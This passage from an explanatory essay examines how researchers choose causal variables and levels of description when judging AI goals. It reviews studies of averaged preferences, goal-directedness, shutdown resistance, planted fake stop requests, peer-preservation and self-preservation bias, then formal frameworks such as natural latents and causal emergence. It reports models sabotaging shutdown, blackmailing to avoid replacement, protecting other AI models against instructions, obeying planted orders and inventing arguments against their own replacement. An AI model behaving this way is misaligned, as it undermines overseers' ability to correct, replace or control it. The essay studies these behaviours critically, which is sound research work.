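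### Averaging as coarse-graining

How researchers average a model's answers also affects what counts as a preference. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. They averaged over the two orders and recorded a 50% preference for the car, the same figure that a model answering at random would get.

| How the model answers | Picks the car when it is A | Picks the car when it is B | Average |
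|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usually "A", sometimes the car | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Always the car | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging merges the two orders into one coarse variable, "how often the model prefers the car". Mazeika and colleagues have a good argument for averaging. GPT-4o took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. Always answering "A" therefore seems to be how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating it as indifference also made the utilities predict choices better in a wide range of models.

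But the coarse variable leaves out the order of the options, which can change what a model buys. If a shopping website always listed the car first, the model in the first row would buy it every time and the one in the second row only half the time. A 50% preference therefore has no single effect on what a model buys, just as a total cholesterol of 200 has no single effect on heart disease. The average is exact if the options are shuffled, but if a site lists the car first 90% of the time, the first model will buy it 90% of the time. Weighting the two orders equally is a choice, like the mix of insurance plans that Xia and Bareinboim used to define "a cheap plan".

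### Ability and effort

Stated preferences may say little about how hard a model works towards a goal. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, expresses effort as a ratio. If R is the model's result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result the model could achieve with its abilities, then

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R^*]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

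A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

R* is hard to find because nobody can observe what a model would have done with full effort. The researchers estimate it by splitting the task into subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

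Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5. In the experiments, every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once.

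Dividing the task differently could change the score. If the researchers had tested height estimation with only one measurement per block, the simulated builder might also have averaged 16 cm, and the same model would have scored 1. Its reluctance to measure again would have counted as a limit on its ability rather than a lack of effort. The paper acknowledges that a task can be divided in several ways, and that a perfect score under one of them doesn't prove that a model is fully goal-directed. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task, and that it can combine the subtasks.

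The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025. Most fell short of a full score, and their ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a trait of the model and not just of the conversation. But instructions also made a difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* similarly found that irrelevant cues resembling a goal could affect an agent, while changes that left the task equally hard did not.

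The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing brevity instead.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, offers a simpler explanation. The models were told to solve the problems and, in some versions, to allow the shutdown, but they weren't told which instruction took priority.

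The researchers added that missing variable. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it went along with the shutdown immediately, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
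| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Harmless delays, such as the model trying to save its work, also counted as failures, so the 93% of runs that failed in the first row weren't necessarily all sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

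The last row works like the step in Kenton and colleagues' test for agency that cuts the links leading out of a variable. The model stopped trying to stay on once doing so no longer helped it finish its task, so in this experiment staying on was a means to finishing the task. Google DeepMind accepts that the models may also have a mild preference for survival, but considers the environment too sensitive to wording to measure it.

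In Palisade's follow-up, clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. The later *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Resistance again depended on how clear and forceful the instruction was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

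In the comments on *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one reader objected that "ambiguity" misses the point, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is reasoning just as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction, in this reader's view, merely outweighs that reasoning. The reply distinguished a goal that a model picks up from its instructions from one that it keeps across contexts. If the goal comes from the instructions, developers should be able to fix the problem by adding a rule that shutdown takes priority. The reader answered that this makes little difference to the danger, because almost any goal a user supplies will give the model a reason to stay on.

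Both sides can accept every row of the table, but they disagree about whether it matters that the goal belongs to the conversation. It matters for what developers should do next, because a better prompt can remove a goal that belongs to the conversation but may not remove one that belongs to the character. It matters less to someone who expects users to give models millions of open-ended tasks without the extra rule.

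Unclear task instructions may not explain every case. Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Anthropic in which most models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, even though they had no assigned goal and the new model would have had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

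### Tests on newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) studied another missing variable, who sent the request. An agent should ignore fake stop orders planted in the files and web pages it reads, but it may mistake a real order for a fake one. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work. In one set of runs the model had no way to check a request, and in the other it knew who its trusted operator was and could verify the operator's signature. They also planted 32 fake requests per model in data that the agent read, without offering a way to check them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

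| Model | Failed to stop, no check available | Failed to stop, check available | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 |

The table as a whole suggests that Fable 5 was being careful about strangers' orders, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost anyone. An analyst who saw only the first column might conclude instead that Fable 5 resists shutdown and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. The versions with and without a check also differed in other ways, such as how the model could reply, so the signature may not account for the whole improvement.

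In recorded sessions with software developers, models failed to stop in only 1.4% of cases, but 61% of those failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was real. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. This fits the earlier finding about incomplete tasks better than it fits a wish to survive, although a model's stated reason may not be its actual one.

Other recent work reports goals that nobody assigned. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), all the models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted against their instructions in order to protect another AI model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) compares this with a Google DeepMind finding that self-preserving behaviour almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Song, one of the study's researchers,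 told Fortune that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such language.

If so, pressure to finish a task can't be the whole explanation. But these goals also depend heavily on context. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that adding information about a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed drive in the network should appear even without a peer, so the increase might instead come from a human-like character that feels solidarity with a colleague. Marks and colleagues would look for this kind of explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

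### Which self a model preserves

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preservation without asking models whether they want to survive. The researchers describe an AI system already in use and a proposed replacement that does slightly better on average, then ask whether to switch. Each model answers once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same figures both times. The researchers count a case as self-preservation if the model recommends keeping the current system when answering as that system, but recommends replacing it when answering as the replacement.

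Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning. Most of the 23 models were above 40%. Many invented drawbacks to switching when they played the current system and dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the replacement.

Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options because they treat order as noise. Averaging over roles in Migliarini and colleagues' study would make a model that always sides with itself look undecided, and would hide what they want to measure. An analyst therefore has to decide which differences are noise before saying what a model prefers.

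The bias is also tied to a role that the prompt assigns. A model that argued for whichever side it was given, as a lawyer does, would score 100% even if it had no preference about what happened to its weights. To distinguish the effect of the role from self-preservation, researchers could ask the model to play a human salesperson for one of the two systems and see whether its recommendations still reversed.

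Migliarini and colleagues found that the rate fell when they described the successor as a continuation of the model's self. Replacement by new weights ends a network, however the prompt describes it. A character can continue in a successor with the same name and values. A conversation ends when the user closes the window, even if the weights stay in use for years.

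## Proposed rules for choosing variables and levels

An analyst who wants to know whether a language model tries to survive must choose whether to study the network, the character or the conversation, and the answer may depend on the choice. Researchers have proposed several general rules for choosing variables. Some pick out one level of description, some allow several, and some only reject bad variables. Researchers support these rules mainly with proofs and small examples.

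### Variables that someone can set

The philosopher Jim Woodward argued in 2016 that some variables are better than others for finding causes. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* credits Woodward with treating the choice of variables as a scientific problem that goes beyond philosophers' analyses of properties. He thought an experimenter should be able to set each variable independently of the others, each setting should have an unambiguous effect, and the relations between variables should stay the same when circumstances change.

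Total cholesterol does badly on all of these. If the model also contains LDL and HDL, nobody can change the total while holding both fixed. Its effect on heart disease is ambiguous, and its relation to the disease differed between the two clinics in the earlier example.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it.

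Kenton and colleagues give similar advice for using their test for agency. The variables should represent things the analyst cares about, either for their own sake or because an agent could use them. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another, so a model that contains LDL should not also contain total cholesterol, since an LDL of 150 rules out a total of 100.

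This advice rules out bad variables but doesn't determine the level of description. LDL and HDL meet its criteria, but a model of the molecules they consist of might too. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether their procedure finds any agents, but they don't say which level to use. They apply the procedure to diagrams of AI systems, such as the recommender and the actor-critic system, and report no experiments on trained networks.

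*A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* defends a more modest standard, which justifies variables by the limits of the available data, measurements and modelling techniques. Most researchers probably choose variables this way. But two groups could then choose different variables for the same AI system. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model would describe it by its answers, while its developers, who can also change its activations, might describe it by its internal features.

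### Natural latents

Two people, or a person and an AI system, may make exactly the same predictions while using different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) treat this as a translation problem and ask when one party can be sure that the other's concepts contain its own.

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Divide the observations into two parts. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

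- Mediation: once we know the latent, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two equal batches. The kind of coin satisfies mediation, because once we know it, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. Redundancy holds only approximately, and it holds better with larger batches. Before any flips, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the kind of coin.

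| Flips in a batch | Average uncertainty left after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits |

With ten flips in each batch, the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They ask how well the second batch predicts which side came up more often in the first. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain, mostly because of coins that are close to fair.

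Their main theorem concerns two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who divide the observations the same way and give them the same probabilities. Each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Any information the two batches share must pass through Bob's latent. If each batch reveals the kind of coin, they share that information, so Bob's latent must reveal it too. Alice can be sure of a translation only if each batch reveals her latent, because Bob could use either batch itself as his latent. If Bob's latent is also natural, the translation works both ways. Small errors in the theorem's conditions lead to only small errors in the translation.

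A natural latent does not always exist, but when one does, it is unique apart from its labels. The rule therefore gives a single level for a given set of observations and a given way of dividing them, though different observations can give a different level. Suppose a patient gives two blood samples on the same day. If the laboratory reports LDL and HDL separately, the pair of values is roughly a natural latent. The total is not, because among patients with a total of 200, a high LDL in one sample still predicts a high LDL in the other. But if the laboratory reports only totals, the total is a natural latent. A doctor and an AI system could then translate "total cholesterol" perfectly, even though setting the total to a given value would still have no single effect on heart disease.

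The same thing happens with goals. Suppose some CoinRun agents seek coins and others run right, and a researcher watches one agent play two batches of levels. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, she can't tell from either batch which goal the agent has. If the coins are placed randomly, she can tell from either batch alone. The agent's goal is therefore a natural latent of the observations only when the coins are placed randomly.

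Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments on trained networks, but they cite signs that different networks learn similar concepts, such as researchers' success in merging models. These signs make it plausible that networks use natural latents, but the shared concepts could also come from similar training data and methods.

### Several levels in one model

Causal abstraction uses a separate model for each level and a map between the models. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) puts all the levels into one model, so total cholesterol can appear next to LDL and HDL.

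Ordinary causal graphs work badly when one variable is computed from another. Suppose we have a list of numbers, their average, and a third quantity equal to the average plus some noise. Once we know either the list or the average, learning the other doesn't help us predict the third quantity. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no causal graph represents both of these facts while also showing that the third quantity depends on the other two. The obvious graph, which runs from the list to the average to the third quantity, doesn't show that the average is uninformative once we know the list.

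A factored space model starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of the factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the cholesterol example, let factor L determine a patient's LDL, H determine their HDL, and N cover everything else that affects a disease whose severity depends on total cholesterol.

| Variable | History |
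|---|---|
| LDL | L |
| HDL | H |
| Total cholesterol | L and H |
| Severity of the disease | L, H and N |

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common, as with LDL and HDL. A variable X comes before a variable Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history and at least one more. LDL therefore comes before total cholesterol, and total cholesterol comes before the disease, even though the total is just a sum and no physical process produces it from LDL.

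Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. Independence that holds only for particular probabilities therefore doesn't count. For example, if we toss two fair coins, the result of the first doesn't change the probability that the two match. But if the second coin is slightly biased towards heads, a head on the first makes a match slightly more likely, so the first coin and the match are not structurally independent. A more general version of the theorem covers independence given a third variable.

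The framework doesn't select a level, and the analyst has to supply the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every probability distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others. With a single factor, all variables that vary have the same history, so LDL and HDL no longer count as independent. Including total cholesterol in the model also doesn't settle what setting the total to 200 means. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to neural networks and suggest that a theory covering several levels might help in understanding agents by their goals, but they don't develop either idea.

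### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and co-authors proposed in 2013 that the best level of description is the one with the strongest causal relationships, which may be a coarse one. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) explains that, in this theory, causal emergence occurs when coarse-graining a system strengthens its causal effects.

The theory applies to systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. It measures causal strength by effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the average amount that knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

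$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - H(\text{next state} \mid \text{chosen state}),$$

where H is uncertainty in bits.

In this example, an AI agent moves at random between three tasks and never turns itself off. Once someone else turns it off, it stays off. The table gives the probability of each next state.

| Current state | Task A next | Task B next | Task C next | Off next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
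| Task B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Task C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets all four states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that she chose a task leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits, and knowing that she chose "off" leaves none. The uncertainty left, averaged over her four choices, is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. If the tasks are merged into one state, "running", the agent keeps running when she sets it running and stays off when she turns it off. Knowing her choice then removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so the effective information is 1 bit, and the coarse description is the better one under the theory.

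However, the experimenter used a different mix of interventions in each description. Three quarters of them set the agent running in the fine description, but only half did in the coarse one. If she had kept the original proportions after merging the tasks, the coarse description would also have scored 0.81 bits and there would have been no emergence. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that critics had objected to assuming that interventions are equally frequent, but still recommends the assumption. Hoel argues that we would otherwise have to weight a light switch and a bulb by the number of atoms in each to judge how strongly the switch controls the bulb.

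Hoel's revision makes the theory depend less on this assumption. It divides effective information by the logarithm of the number of states, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{EI}{\log_2 n}.$$

The agent scores 0.41 with four states. With two states, it scores 1 if the experimenter sets them equally often and 0.81 if she keeps the original proportions. The coarse description scores higher in both cases, which supports Hoel's claim that the revised theory can detect emergence without equally frequent interventions. But with the original proportions, both levels have 0.81 bits of effective information, and the score rises only because the formula divides by 1 instead of 2. A critic could reasonably reply that having fewer states makes the description simpler but adds nothing to the system's causal power.

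The original theory picks the single level with the highest effective information, while the revised one can credit several levels. The analyst merges states step by step and credits each rise in the score to the level that produced it. In one of Hoel's examples, a system with eight states starts with a score of 0.66. The score reaches 1 when the analyst has merged four states that behave identically, and merging more states adds nothing. Hoel discards any merged description that gets the system's later behaviour wrong, much as causal abstraction would.

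Finding the best levels is hard in large systems, since even 20 states can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways. Hoel suggests shortcuts, but acknowledges that the revised theory so far follows only one sequence of merges at a time. The review *Emergence* (2025) notes that the original theory requires the analyst to choose a coarse-graining beforehand. It also describes applying the theory to protein networks in more than 1,800 species, where multicellular organisms generally showed more causal emergence than single-celled ones. For AI, Hoel cites an earlier study in which effective information responded to changes in neural networks as they learned, and suggests using the revised theory in interpretability and safety research.

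A high score is not evidence of a goal. A rock that stays wherever someone puts it gets a perfect score, because each position leads reliably to itself.

### Where the rules disagree

The agent with three tasks is an easy case. "Running or off" is also a natural latent between the agent's current state and its next one, because either state reveals whether the agent is running and, once we know that, the current task doesn't help predict the next one. Setting the variable to "running" is unambiguous because the task someone starts the agent on doesn't affect whether it keeps running.

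If task A harms users and the other two don't, setting the agent to "running" no longer has a single effect on users, so the merged variable fails Woodward's criteria. The verdicts from the other rules don't change, because the harm doesn't affect how one state leads to the next.

| Rule | Levels it picks | What the analyst chooses first | Verdict on "running or off" if task A is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
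| Woodward's criteria | Any that pass | The effects of interest | Reject it |
| Natural latents | At most one | The observations and how to divide them | Keep it |
| Factored space models | None | The factors | Allow it alongside the tasks |
| Causal emergence | One in the original theory, possibly several in the revision | The states and how often to set each one | Keep it |

Woodward's criteria give a safety analyst the most useful answer here, but only because the analyst has already said that harm to users matters. Choosing whichever frame predicts best would also require her to say what she wants to predict.

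### Which actions count as interventions

Woodward's criteria and causal emergence both assume that we know which real actions set a variable to a given value. In the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues, Sofia accepted an action as an intervention only if its results matched her model, so no experiment could prove her wrong. They also prove that it is surprisingly hard to avoid her position. It follows from four requirements that all sound reasonable:

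- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the analyst has listed.
- An action that creates a dependence the model's graph doesn't allow is not an intervention.

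To see why, suppose an action changes the variables in a way the graph allows. Because an intervention may replace the rules for as many variables as necessary, some intervention in the model predicts exactly those results. The action therefore counts as that intervention, even if the analyst hadn't listed it, and can't also count as one with different predictions. Actions whose results the graph doesn't allow never count as interventions. So no action can count as an intervention whose predicted results fail to appear.

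To escape this problem, an analyst has to give up one of the requirements. She could, for instance, accept only interventions that set a variable without regard to its usual causes. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this rule to a version of the cholesterol example in which an action raises average LDL, and so the average total, by one unit. A model fitted to untreated patients predicts that the average disease score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2. Sofia could defend the model by saying that the action must also have changed how disease depends on the total. Under the rule she can't use that defence, so the result refutes the model even if nobody measures LDL or HDL. However, a strict rule can also reject sensible models if the list of possible actions is long enough.

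Another option is to count only the simplest way of setting a variable, which requires a measure of simplicity. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, a figure can go to any of six positions. The three on the left have rewards of 1, −1 and 1, and the three on the right have −1, 1 and −1. When the figure chooses at random, two thirds of its visits to the left earn a reward of 1, so a coarse model that records only the side predicts that going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3.

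The model is right if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, because the figure is then equally likely to end up in each of the three positions. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, the figure always goes to the middle position, where the reward is −1, and the model is wrong. The mix of insurance plans that defined "a cheap plan" raised the same problem.

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a system has no unique causal representation. Even a variable that is always 0 counts as a representation, so an analyst needs further criteria to find a useful level. In a comment on *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a co-author of their paper calls this problem one of the main reasons to doubt that Pearl's framework will be a good mathematical framework for agency. But the post itself suggests that an analyst can justify each model by a finer one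 until she reaches a level that everyone trusts, such as physics or computation.

Trained networks have such a level, because setting one activation to 0.3 is a definite operation. Setting a model's honesty is much less clearly defined. Developers might try to increase it by training the model on human ratings, or by constitutional AI, which trains it to follow written principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. Suppose both methods make a model admit more of its mistakes, but one also makes it refuse more questions, and users trust that version less. One researcher might conclude that honesty reduces trust, while another might blame the refusals. To test either claim, they would first have to agree on how much else about the model may change when someone makes it more honest.
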